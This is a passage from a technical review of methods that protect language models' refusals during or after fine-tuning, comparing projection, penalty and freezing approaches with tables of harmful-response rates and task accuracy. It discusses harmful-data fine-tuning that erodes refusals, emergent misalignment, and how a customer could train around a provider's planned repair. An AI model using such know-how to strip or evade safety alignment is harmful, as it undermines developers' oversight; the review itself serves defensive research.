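Of the three methods in the table, averaging and layer selection are special cases of projection. Setting every P_ℓ to λI gives averaging, and setting each one to λ_ℓI gives layer selection, so a provider who knew the best matrices would do at least as well with projection as with either of the others. In practice, a provider can choose λ by testing ten merged models, but P_ℓ for a layer of Llama-2 is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix that has to be estimated from a few hundred prompts or a difference between weights.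 Seth and colleagues likewise argue that the more targeted a repair is, the more it depends on locating safety correctly. If harmful prompts and the task use the same directions, even the best matrix does no better than averaging.

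## The objection that safety has no subspace of its own

Projection loses its advantage over averaging if the damage to refusals and the learning for the task always lie in the same directions. Removing directions that carry 40% of each would then achieve no more than shrinking the whole update by 40%. Constraints during training would have the same problem, because blocking any direction would reduce the learning as much as the damage.

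*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) argues that safety in aligned models is entangled with general learning and that no linear subspace holds it alone. An earlier version was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. The word "Linearly" matters because all four experiments test only for linear subspaces, so they can't rule out a more complicated kind of separation.

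They used five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each, they computed the alignment matrix V and took its strongest output directions as the candidate safety subspace. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA use much the same directions.

### Keeping only the alignment directions

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model twice, once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails. They kept only the part of each update that lay inside the candidate subspace. For comparison, they also projected the updates onto the same number of random directions. They measured maths learning by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini grade answers to AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

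If the subspace carried only safety, confining the harmful update to it should do more damage than confining it to random directions, and the maths update should gain nothing. These are the results when the projection kept half of the available directions:

| Maths accuracy (%) / harm grade | Aligned model | Full update | Alignment directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47 / 1.55 | 61 / 2.09 | 55 / 1.92 | 53 / 1.74 |
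| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61 / 1.47 | 72 / 2.16 | 65 / 1.81 | 64 / 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74 / 1.30 | 81 / 2.12 | 76 / 1.66 | 75 / 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 / 2.80 | 36 / 4.07 | 25 / 3.51 | 22 / 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 1.74 | 30 / 3.41 | 26 / 2.61 | 25 / 2.15 |

Projecting updates onto the alignment directions increased both harm and maths accuracy more than projecting them onto random directions did. Both kinds of direction kept the same share of an update's energy, for maths and harmful training alike, and that share grew steadily with the number of directions. The larger effect therefore didn't come from keeping more of the update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in the alignment directions has a large effect on behavior.

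The results suggest a weaker conclusion, that the alignment directions are mostly general but somewhat specific to safety. Averaged over the five models, they kept 54% of the rise in harm and 47% of the gain in accuracy, while random directions kept 30% and 35%. Their advantage over random directions was about twice as large for harm as for maths. It was clearly larger for harm in four of the models and about equal in Llama-3.2-1B. The exact ratio is unreliable because the accuracies are rounded to whole points, and one point is a seventh of the total gain for Qwen-2.5-7B.

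That tendency counts against Safe LoRA, which treats the part of an update inside the alignment subspace as the safe part. In this experiment, that part did more harm than an equally large random part. The same doubt applies to the block that CSULoRA preserves. Since both methods can restore refusals despite this, it is more likely that they do so by shrinking the update.

Since V doesn't isolate safety, the researchers also fine-tuned base models on BeaverTails answers labelled safe and subtracted the base weights. The pattern was similar, but these models weren't very safe. The training lowered Llama-2-7B's harm grade only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scores 1.74. A matrix built from such a model may therefore capture little of what makes a model safe.

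### Removing the alignment directions

The second experiment is closer to a real repair. Ponkshe and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the strongest alignment directions from the update. As they removed more directions, harm and accuracy fell together. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harm fell at a similar rate, so targeting the alignment subspace was slightly worse than choosing at random.

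Further checks on the two smaller Qwen models suggest that the lower harm grades didn't come from a broken or overcautious model. General knowledge scores stayed within about a point in both projection experiments, and the models refused no more than 6% of harmless prompts. The researchers also projected ten layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B one at a time and found no layer in which they could separate safety from maths.

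However, the tables for this experiment don't match its description. For Llama-2-7B, the harm grade is 1.77 at a setting of 1% and 2.74 at 99%, compared with 1.74 for the aligned model and 3.08 for the full update. If the setting were the share of directions removed, removing just 1% would have undone nearly all of the training. The captions describe the projection that keeps the alignment directions, so the tables probably show results for that projection instead.

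This matters most at the smallest setting. In a layer of Llama-2-7B with 4,096 output directions, 1% is about 40 directions, close to the size of the subspace that SaLoRA protects. Removing a quarter or half of all directions will hurt task performance whatever those directions represent. A small safety subspace would be detectable when only a few dozen directions are removed, but the tables don't include those results.

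The experiment is evidence against cleaning a contaminated update by deleting large parts of the alignment subspace. It provides little evidence about directions from other sources.

### Comparing the directions of different updates

A safety subspace might exist somewhere outside the strongest directions of V. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. For each update they took the strongest directions, enough to cover a chosen share of its energy, and made them the columns of a matrix Q. The overlap between two updates is then

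$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when they are identical, or when one contains the other. Two random subspaces score max(k₁, k₂)/d on average in d dimensions, so two sets of 400 directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.1 by chance.

The researchers expected that if a safety subspace existed, the harmful update would resemble the alignment update, since the harmful update weakens the refusals that the alignment update created. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but the harmful and alignment updates were never the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the closest pair was the harmful and maths updates. In the models the researchers had safety-tuned themselves, the maths update was closest to the safety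 update. A version of Llama-3.2-1B trained for safety with a different method, direct preference optimization, gave consistent results.

This rules out the simplest picture, in which safety training and harmful training mostly change one shared set of directions and maths training leaves it alone. It doesn't rule out a smaller safety subspace. Suppose the updates use these perpendicular directions, each with equal energy:

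| Update | Directions used |
|---|---|
| Maths | a, b, c |
| Harmful | a, b, s |
| Alignment | s, d, e |

The harmful update shares two of its three directions with the maths update (an overlap of 0.67) but only one, s, with the alignment update (0.33). Yet if s alone controls refusals, projecting it out protects safety completely without harming the maths task. The overall overlap is misleading because it counts every strong direction equally, regardless of what each one does.

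The comparison is also uneven because the maths and harmful updates start from the same aligned model and use the same training recipe, while the alignment update comes from the developer's much longer training of the base model. The shared starting point and recipe could make the maths and harmful updates alike for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Safe and harmful prompts inside the model

The first three experiments use directions taken from weights, so they don't directly test GuardSpace, SaLoRA or LSSF, which take their directions from activations. In the fourth, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, through an aligned model and two fine-tuned versions of it. They recorded each layer's activations at the last generated token and applied the same overlap measure.

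Maths and harmful prompts shared more of their strong directions than expected by chance. The two sets of harmful prompts weren't always closer to each other than to the maths prompts. In follow-up tests on the smallest Qwen model, the finding held when the researchers used earlier tokens and when they replaced the maths prompts with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals.

The strongest activation directions aren't specific to harmful prompts, but a model can separate two kinds of prompt along a weak direction. Suppose harmful prompts produce activations of (10, 1) and harmless ones (10, −1). The strongest directions of the two groups have an overlap of 0.96, but the sign of the second number always distinguishes them.

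The result is compatible with work on steering, in which researchers change a model's refusals by adding or removing a direction in its activations. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, for instance, found one dominant direction that governs refusal in Llama 3 8B, along with several smaller ones. Ponkshe and colleagues accept such findings but argue that a direction that controls refusals in one model, at one layer, need not be exclusive to safety or stay in place when fine-tuning changes the weights.

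The overlap is a more direct problem for GuardSpace because its projector blocks the strong directions of harmful prompts. In the example, blocking (10, 1) leaves the harmless activation with a fifth of its length. The model can still learn from what remains, but the update must be about five times as large to shift the output by the same amount.

In practice, the constraint seems to reduce task learning only modestly. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation on Llama-2, the projector prevented most of the harm and lowered accuracy by less than a point on GSM8K and about six points on AGNEWS. Both losses look small relative to the safety gained. Overlapping activations show that a constraint will interfere with the task, but not how much.

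*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) tests the reverse case by training a model to be safe while confining the safety updates to the null space of activations from general tasks. The method achieved strong safety results with little loss in maths, coding or instruction following. If safety needed the same directions as general skill, the constraint would have blocked almost all of the safety training. The result shows that a model can learn safety in directions that other tasks barely use, although ordinary alignment training may not use those directions.

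Zhou and colleagues go further and claim that their activation-based subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general capabilities. Their best evidence is that projecting a safety vector kept its effect on refusals and removed its damage to reasoning scores. This would be hard to explain if the directions that affect safety affected general capabilities to the same degree. However, the result concerns adding safety to a model. Removing harm from a customer's update is a different operation and may not affect general capabilities in the same way.

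### Does the choice of coordinates matter?

Kim and colleagues, who developed WSR-Tune, accept that safety and task learning are entangled in a model's ordinary weights. They argue that freezing some of these weights works badly because each safety-relevant direction is spread over many of them, and that rotating the weights first makes each direction easier to protect.

They tested this by fine-tuning a safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B. Attack success is again an average over plain and jailbreak prompts.

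| Entries frozen during fine-tuning | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8 |
| 10% of original weights | 34.0 |
| 30% of original weights | 21.4 |
| 50% of original weights | 18.4 |
| 10% in rotated coordinates | 14.7 |

Freezing a tenth of the rotated entries protected refusals better than freezing half of the original weights. The toy layer shows why this can happen. Changing any of its four original weights changes the output for the harmful prompt (1, 1), so a method that freezes original weights has to freeze all four to keep that output fixed. In rotated coordinates, freezing two entries is enough, which leaves the other two free for the task.

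The comparison doesn't report task accuracy for these five runs, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost at each level of protection. The ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat does report accuracy, but rotation's advantage there is much smaller. Rotation lowered attack success by only about two points, no more than the variation between similar runs, and it also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Rotation may help most when the model's initial safety training is weak, but two models aren't enough to tell.

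Kim and colleagues also measured how selective the protection is. Using 256 held-out safety examples and 256 held-out maths examples, they calculated how much of each layer's activity falls on frozen entries. In the original coordinates, freezing 10% of entries covered 32% of the safety activity and 29% of the maths activity, a ratio of 1.12. In rotated coordinates, it covered 53% and 36%, a ratio of 1.48. Rotation makes the protection more selective, but it also increases the share of maths activity covered. They say that this doesn't imply complete separation.

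None of this contradicts the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the angle between two subspaces, so their measure would give the same score in the rotated layer. The rotation does change which constraints a method can impose by freezing a small number of entries. WSR-Tune's results suggest that a provider can work with entangled directions without removing the entanglement.

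### Conflicting gradients are not separate gradients

The argument from gradients is easy to overstate. SPF relies on the finding by Zhang, Hu and colleagues that safety and task gradients often conflict, and gradients can conflict only if they share directions. In the earlier example with two weights, removing the conflict reduced the expected progress on the task by about 30%. If the two gradients were perpendicular, a small training step on the task would barely change refusals, and SPF would have nothing to remove.

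Removing the conflict should still require only a small change if the safety gradient occupies only a few directions. *Safety at One Shot* reports that the 20 strongest directions held between 86% and 95% of the safety gradient's energy across four models. But a layer's gradient can't have more directions than the example has tokens, so some of this concentration would appear for any short example, including a maths one.

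The same paper compares subspaces with the formula that Ponkshe and colleagues use, and reports overlaps between 0.75 and 0.94. These overlaps are between the gradient of one refusal example and the average gradient of many. The high values support using one refusal in place of many, but they don't directly answer the objection because they don't measure how much the safety directions overlap with the task's.

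The repair results are a stronger answer. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with 100 harmful examples mixed in, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 93.6%. Further training on one refusal example reduced it to zero, and accuracy stayed at 84.7%. In Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success fell below its level before fine-tuning, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Some changes to the weights can therefore improve safety without a proportional loss of accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues' claim that safety gains come "only at a proportional cost to utility" may still be true of deleting alignment directions from a finished update.

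The two sides therefore measure different things. Ponkshe and colleagues find that the strongest directions of safety, harm and task learning largely coincide. The replies mostly measure how much task performance a model loses when a method protects or restores its refusals, and the loss is often small. Both results can be true if refusals depend on a small part of a shared space, or if the task has enough other directions to use. The evidence is strong enough to reject the alignment matrix as a way to locate safety, but not to reject subspaces built from activations or gradients.

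### An experiment that would decide it

A better test would vary only the source of the directions. A researcher could fine-tune one aligned model on maths mixed with harmful examples, then build subspaces of equal size from the alignment matrix, activations on harmful prompts, safety gradients, and activations on harmless prompts. Removing each subspace from the same update, at sizes from ten to a thousand directions, would give a curve for each source of the rate of harmful responses against task accuracy. Shrinking the whole update by different amounts would give another curve for comparison.

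If safety has no directions of its own, the curves should roughly coincide. Otherwise, at least one of the subspaces built from safety data should give a lower harmful rate than both the harmless-prompt subspace and plain shrinking at the same accuracy. The harmless-prompt subspace, which none of the experiments above includes, is the important control because it would show whether a method has found directions that matter for safety or only directions that are strong in general.

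The researcher should repeat the test on a task such as computer security, where a customer's legitimate prompts resemble harmful ones. Maths has little in common with most harmful requests, so a subspace that separates the two might still block much of what a security company needs its model to learn.

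## Whether the same projection works better during training or after it

GuardSpace and Safe LoRA use different safety subspaces and apply them at different times, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of timing. To isolate it, we have to compare applying the same projector throughout training with applying it once at the end.

### Why constrained training reaches a lower task loss

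Let S be the set of updates that a projector P leaves unchanged, and let L(Δ) be the training loss after an update Δ. Ordinary training that runs to completion finds Δ\*, the update with the lowest loss overall, and a post-hoc repair replaces it with PΔ\*. Constrained training finds Δ_S, the update with the lowest loss inside S. Since PΔ\* is also in S, it can't have a lower loss than the best update there:

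$$L(\Delta_S) \le L(P\Delta^*)$$

This holds for a loss of any shape. It also covers LoRA, because projecting an adapter never raises its rank.

How much constrained training gains depends on the curvature of the loss. Take a model with two weights whose best values, measured from the starting point, are (1, 1):

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} x-1 & y-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x-1 \\ y-1\end{pmatrix} = (x-1)^2 + (x-1)(y-1) + (y-1)^2$$

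Suppose the projector allows movement only along the first axis.

| | Update | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Free training | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Free training, then projection | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Constrained training | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

With y held at 0, the loss is (x − 1)² − (x − 1) + 1, which is lowest at x = 1.5. The extra 0.5 makes up for some of what the second weight would have done.

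This is possible because the off-diagonal 1s in the curvature matrix make the best value of each weight depend on the other. If they were zero, the best x would be 1 whatever y was, and constrained training would end at the same point as projection. In general, if the first row of the matrix is (h₁₁, h₁₂) and the projector blocks a movement of b, constrained training lowers the loss by h₁₂²b²/(2h₁₁) more than projection does, which is 0.25 here.

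In a real layer with a projector on the input side, the off-diagonal terms come from task activations that contain allowed and blocked directions together. The toy layer's task input (1, 0) contains equal parts of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so training could recover the full shift. With a projector on the output side, as in Safe LoRA, training can compensate only if later layers combine allowed and blocked outputs so that one can replace the other.

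### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality applies to training loss at the optimum. Real fine-tuning stops after a few epochs, and a projector can make the optimum harder to reach. SaLoRA's projector did this until Li and colleagues changed where training started. A lower training loss also doesn't guarantee better accuracy on new examples. In most of Farn and colleagues' merging tests, for example, shrinking the update raised the task score.

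The inequality also does not measure safety. In the example, constrained training moves 1.5 along the allowed axis, while the projected update moves only 1. If that axis affects refusals even slightly, constrained training does 50% more damage. When the fine-tuning data includes harmful examples, a lower training loss may come partly from learning those examples better.

A provider who repairs the model afterwards can also measure the damage before choosing what to remove. Halving the second coordinate instead of deleting it gives (1, 0.5), with a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.75 from constrained training. If the model still refuses harmful requests at 0.5, that repair is the better option.

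The choice of projection threshold can greatly affect how often a model refuses harmful prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples and then applied a variant of Safe LoRA's projection. The model refused at most 4% of harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.5, 52% to 80% at 0.7, and 88% to 96% when every adapter was projected.

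### AsFT: a penalty on leaving the alignment subspace

*AsFT* brings Safe LoRA's alignment subspace into training. It splits the update into a part inside the subspace, CΔW, and a part outside, (I − C)ΔW, and adds a penalty on the outside part to the task loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert (I-C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2$$

The researchers set λ to 1 by default. The harmful rate fell as λ rose, and accuracy stayed stable until λ passed 10.

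In the two-weight example, suppose the second axis lies outside the subspace, so the penalty is λy². With λ = 0.75, training ends at (1.25, 0.5), where the task loss is 0.1875. Training without the penalty and then halving y also gives y = 0.5, but with a task loss of 0.25. Acting during training therefore has an advantage with soft constraints too.

CSULoRA is close to a post-hoc version of this penalty, but Marchenko Breneur and colleagues balance their penalty against the distance from the trained update instead of against the task loss. In effect, CSULoRA treats the curvature matrix as the identity, so it leaves x unchanged when it shrinks y.

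AsFT defines C with Safe LoRA's exact formula, so it has the same full-rank problem. In a square layer the penalty would be zero, leaving ordinary fine-tuning, but the reported results clearly differ from those of ordinary fine-tuning. If the software uses Safe LoRA's faster form instead, I − C is probably close to I, and the penalty would be roughly λ‖ΔW‖², which discourages large updates in any direction.

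### The "narrow safety basin"

The case for penalizing those directions builds on earlier work that found a "safety basin" around aligned models: moving the weights a short way in a random direction leaves safety intact, but moving them further makes it fall sharply. *AsFT* argues that the basin is long and narrow, so a model can move far along the alignment direction (that of the alignment matrix V) and stay safe, but even small steps perpendicular to it can be dangerous.

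In Llama-2, the weights could move 0.129 along the alignment direction before safety failed, but only 0.010 along the direction of an update trained on harmful data. The corresponding distances were 0.659 and 0.015 for Qwen-2, and 0.307 and 0.005 for Gemma-2. The basin of safe weights is evidently much longer along the alignment direction.

That doesn't make perpendicular directions dangerous in general. The harmful direction comes from training a model to answer harmful requests, so following it unsurprisingly does damage quickly. Almost every other direction is also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, including the random ones the earlier work found fairly safe. A better test would compare perpendicular updates of the same size from benign tasks, harmful data and random noise.

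The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and measured the cosine between each update and the alignment direction. The cosine averaged 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than random directions are.

The random baseline looks wrong, however. The cosine between two random directions in N dimensions is typically about 1/√N. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, which gives

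$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096 \times 4096}} = \frac{1}{4096} \approx 0.00024$$

The reported baseline is about 35 times larger. A typical cosine of 0.0085 would fit vectors with only about 14,000 entries. Cosines between single random directions should scatter around zero, but the six reported values all fall between 0.00848 and 0.00850. Averaging absolute cosines over many small pieces of the model could produce values this close together, but a fair comparison would then require averaging the cosines for the harmful updates in the same way.

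The cosine between the harmful updates and the alignment direction is about 2.6 times as large as expected by chance for one such matrix. Across the whole model, which has billions of weights, the expected value is smaller and the excess greater. Harmful updates are still almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, as nearly all directions are in a space this large. A slight excess over chance would also fit the overlaps between updates that Ponkshe and colleagues found.

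An ablation gives more direct support. Penalizing the part of the update outside the alignment subspace lowered the harmful rate, while penalizing the part inside left it high at every strength. The basin argument predicts this result, but we would also expect it if C is close to zero in most directions, since the first penalty would then restrain nearly the whole update and the second almost nothing.

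An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the directions used in Safe LoRA's projection matter to some extent. Projection left between 8% and 17% of each update's size. Lee and colleagues also shrank each update to the same size without changing its direction. After one form of ordinary harmful training, refusals reached 88% to 96% with projection and 48% to 78% with shrinking. After another, they reached 80% to 94% with projection and 28% to 70% with shrinking. Shrinking therefore explains much of the repair but not all of it. AsFT needs the same kind of control, a run that penalizes the update's size regardless of its direction.

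### AsFT against Safe LoRA

The *AsFT* researchers compared the two methods by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples from AGNEWS at five poison ratios.

| Harmful rate / accuracy (%) | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.4 / 82.9 | 16.4 / 81.0 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 24.4 / 84.3 | 46.8 / 83.8 | 21.5 / 83.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4 / 82.9 | 1.6 / 78.6 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.2 / 82.2 | 20.0 / 80.0 | 6.8 / 81.0 |
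| AsFT | 1.6 / 83.0 | 2.0 / 84.3 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 6.8 / 84.5 | 6.0 / 82.8 | 4.1 / 83.8 |

AsFT has better average safety and accuracy, but its safety advantage comes entirely from the highest poison ratio. Over the other four ratios, Safe LoRA averages 3.5% on safety and AsFT 3.6%. AsFT's accuracy advantage is more consistent, between 2.3 and 5.7 points at every ratio above zero. On clean data, Safe LoRA's scores are identical to those of ordinary fine-tuning, so it probably left every layer unchanged.

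When a tenth of the AGNEWS examples were harmful, AsFT had a lower harmful rate and higher accuracy than Safe LoRA on Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2. On GSM8K with Llama-2, AsFT had a harmful rate of 14.4% and an accuracy of 26.0%, compared with 36.0% and 23.6% for Safe LoRA.

The researchers suggest that Safe LoRA loses accuracy because it changes some layers abruptly and leaves their neighbors unchanged. This is the same off-diagonal effect, but between layers. Each layer has adapted to the others, so replacing one layer's update makes the rest fit less well. A penalty during training lets all the layers adjust together.

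That explanation is plausible, and the accuracy figures fit it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. AsFT acts on every adapted layer, while Safe LoRA acts only on layers that fail its test. Their strengths also depend on unrelated settings, λ for AsFT and the threshold τ for Safe LoRA. A comparison that isolated timing would use the same C in the same layers, tune both methods to the same harmful rate, and then compare task accuracy.

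The choice of harm measure could also change the ranking. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that conclusions about safety-preserving methods depend on the measure, and reports large swings in harmfulness while Qwen models learned two question-answering tasks. In the AsFT experiments, though, a second safety classifier closely agreed with the first.

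### Tests that apply one constraint at both times

Lee and colleagues' main experiment is close to a test of timing alone, although they designed it to find out whether a provider can protect refusals by freezing the layers where the damage appears. Freezing a layer is the simplest kind of projection, since it sets that layer's update to zero.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, updating every layer. Then they ran the damaged model and the original on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's at every token. This has the same effect as deleting the updates from every layer up to that one, because the later layers receive exactly what the original's earlier layers produce. In a separate run, they froze layers 0 to 17 before training on the harmful examples.

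| Layers without an update | When | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 0 to 15 | Removed after training | 77–91% |
| 0 to 18 | Removed after training | 90–93% |
| 0 to 17 | Frozen during training | 0–1% |

The original model refused 92% to 96%. Removing the early layers' updates after training restored most refusals, while freezing nearly the same layers during training protected almost none. The inequality helps to explain this, because the harmful answers were the task here and the model learned them another way under the constraint. The layer at which the original activations could restore refusal moved from 15 to 27 or 28, so the damage had shifted to layers that were not frozen. In the tightest version, which left only four layers unfrozen, the average update in each trainable matrix grew to about 1.6 times its usual size.

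This doesn't mean that providers should always wait until after training. A customer who expected the provider to reset the first 18 layers could train only the others, as in the frozen run, and leave the provider nothing to remove. Freezing also protected the model well when Lee and colleagues used only five harmful examples, perhaps because so few examples caused little harmful change in the layers still being trained.

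Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the opposite with a projector on activations. Nadaf studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one area starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The main differences between the two sets of activations defined the subspace.

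Without projection, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. Projecting the original subspace out only after fine-tuning, as the model generated answers, removed just 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). The subspace therefore mattered much more for learning the behavior than for expressing it.

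The constrained model also stopped showing the narrow behavior it was trained on. Its score for that behavior fell from 0.902 to zero, exceeding the five-point limit Nadaf had set. The score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so a model that gives good advice everywhere necessarily scores zero. Because the trained task was giving bad advice, the experiment doesn't show how the projection would affect performance on a customer's legitimate task.

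Timing made little difference when Nadaf applied the subspace to weights. Projecting it out of the weight gradient during training left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection, and three edits to the finished weights also failed to remove the behavior. In one of these edits, only 0.3% of the weight change lay inside the subspace. A subspace that works in activations may have no simple counterpart in the weights, in which case better timing won't help.

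A smaller experiment also favors acting during training. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) studied small models that had learned to write insecure code from examples labelled as code to avoid, and switched off four internal features linked to this behavior. Doing so while the model generated code left the rate of insecure code at 88%, but doing so during fine-tuning brought it down to zero. But the rate before any fine-tuning was 16.7%, and training on extra examples of secure code had only reduced it to 10%, so a fall to zero suggests that the constrained training did more than prevent the model from learning the bad examples.

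Using the same vector during and after training doesn't isolate the effect of timing if the model also changes. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) adds a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and, for comparison, subtracts the same vector while the original instruct model generates answers. That model has had no fine-tuning to correct. Adding or subtracting a vector also differs from projecting it out. Nadaf cites an experiment in which subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because training compensated for the subtraction.

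Outside safety research, *POME* (2025) shows that a single correction after training can sometimes replace one at every step. Its method evens out the strengths of a finished update's singular directions, as some optimizers do throughout training, and it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in tests of maths, code and commonsense reasoning. However, it doesn't permanently block any directions, so training has less to work around.

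The results from Lee and colleagues and from Nadaf are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the constraint leaves another route to the unwanted behavior. Freezing 18 layers left 14 in which the model could learn to comply, while Nadaf's projection apparently left no usable route to broad misalignment. If so, a constraint during training works best when its subspace covers nearly all the directions that produce the behavior, or when the data creates little pressure to learn the behavior through other directions. When the subspace is incomplete, removing the same directions after training can work better, provided that the customer didn't anticipate the repair while training.

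Neither experiment measures the tradeoff between refusals and accuracy on a harmless task, which is the one that matters to most customers. No published test appears to measure it by applying the same refusal projector during training in one model and after training in another. GuardSpace would suit such a test. A researcher could train its adapter on GSM8K once with the projector and once without, multiply the second run's finished update by the same projector, and compare the two models. If the task's activations overlap with those of harmful prompts as much as Ponkshe and colleagues found, the model trained with the projector should be noticeably more accurate.

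## Safety and task accuracy after fine-tuning on benign data

Nobody has isolated the effect of a safety method's timing on refusals, so a provider has to choose between methods that differ in several ways at once. The simplest comparisons use harmless data, where a good method should preserve refusals while letting the model learn the task. SaLoRA and WSR-Tune, which act during training, and SafeMERGE, which acts afterwards, each did best in a large comparison of this kind in its own paper.

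### SaLoRA against Safe LoRA on Alpaca

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four aligned models on Alpaca for one epoch. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers to AdvBench prompts that they had kept out of SaLoRA's calibration data. These are the harmful rates with adapters of rank 16:

| Harmful rate (%) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
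| Aligned model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 47.8 |
| Plain LoRA | 23.7 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 82.5 |
| LoRA with Self-Reminder | 11.7 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 79.6 |
| Safe LoRA | 15.7 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 63.0 |
| SaLoRA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 31.7 |
| SaLoRA with Self-Reminder | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 15.7 |

Self-Reminder changes no weights. It adds an instruction to each prompt that reminds the model to answer responsibly.

On Llama-2-7B, Safe LoRA reversed about a third of the increase in harmful answers, leaving a rate of 15.7%, while SaLoRA prevented 85% of the increase, leaving 3.5%. The published rates mostly differ by multiples of about 0.7 points, which suggests roughly 140 test prompts. The two rates would then represent about 22 unsafe answers for Safe LoRA and five for SaLoRA. That gap is too wide to come from the choice of prompts, and SaLoRA also beat Safe LoRA on the other three models and at rank 32.

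The comparison doesn't include task accuracy, because Alpaca has no standard measure of it. Li and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate run on commonsense questions, where they compared SaLoRA with plain LoRA and two other adapter methods, but not with Safe LoRA or the other repairs. We therefore can't tell how much task accuracy Safe LoRA would have kept, or whether a higher threshold would have narrowed the gap without losing too much accuracy.

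Plain LoRA also reduced safety less in the commonsense run, where Llama-2-7B's harmful rate was between 5.8% and 8.5%, depending on the rank. SaLoRA kept it between 0% and 1.4%.

### WSR-Tune on six models

Kim and colleagues published a broader comparison to support WSR-Tune. They fine-tuned four models on GSM8K and two on MATH, a set of competition problems. As before, attack success is an average over plain and jailbreak prompts, with refusal keywords as the judge. The results for three of the models show how much the ranking varies:

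| Attack success / accuracy (%) | Acts | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | – | 20.8 / 41.2 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 3.6 / 67.3 |
| SN-Tune | During | 27.2 / 39.0 | 54.4 / 13.6 | 37.6 / 69.5 |
| AsFT | During | 5.3 / 19.7 | 3.4 / 5.7 | 3.7 / 71.6 |
| WSR-Tune | During | 6.9 / 39.0 | 5.6 / 13.7 | 2.7 / 70.8 |
| RESTA | After | 10.6 / 36.9 | 6.7 / 10.6 | 1.8 / 66.9 |
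| Safe Delta | After | 5.6 / 19.8 | 4.6 / 1.2 | 3.8 / 66.9 |

Whether a method acts during or after training doesn't by itself predict how well it ranks. WSR-Tune, which acts during training, has the best balance of safety and task accuracy on Llama-2, but SN-Tune also acts during training and is the worst method in all three columns. SN-Tune freezes neurons that appear to matter for safety, and on Llama-3.1 it left the model almost six times as vulnerable as ordinary fine-tuning did. On Qwen, RESTA, which repairs the weights after training, has the lowest attack success rate.

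AsFT and Safe Delta look safest on Llama-2-7B, but they have less than half the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Their GSM8K scores, 19.7% and 19.8%, differ by about one correct answer out of 1,319, and on Llama-2-13B both score 28.43%. AsFT penalizes updates during training and Safe Delta trims them afterwards, so it would be odd if both had partly learned the task to the same degree. More likely, both kept the models close to where they started.

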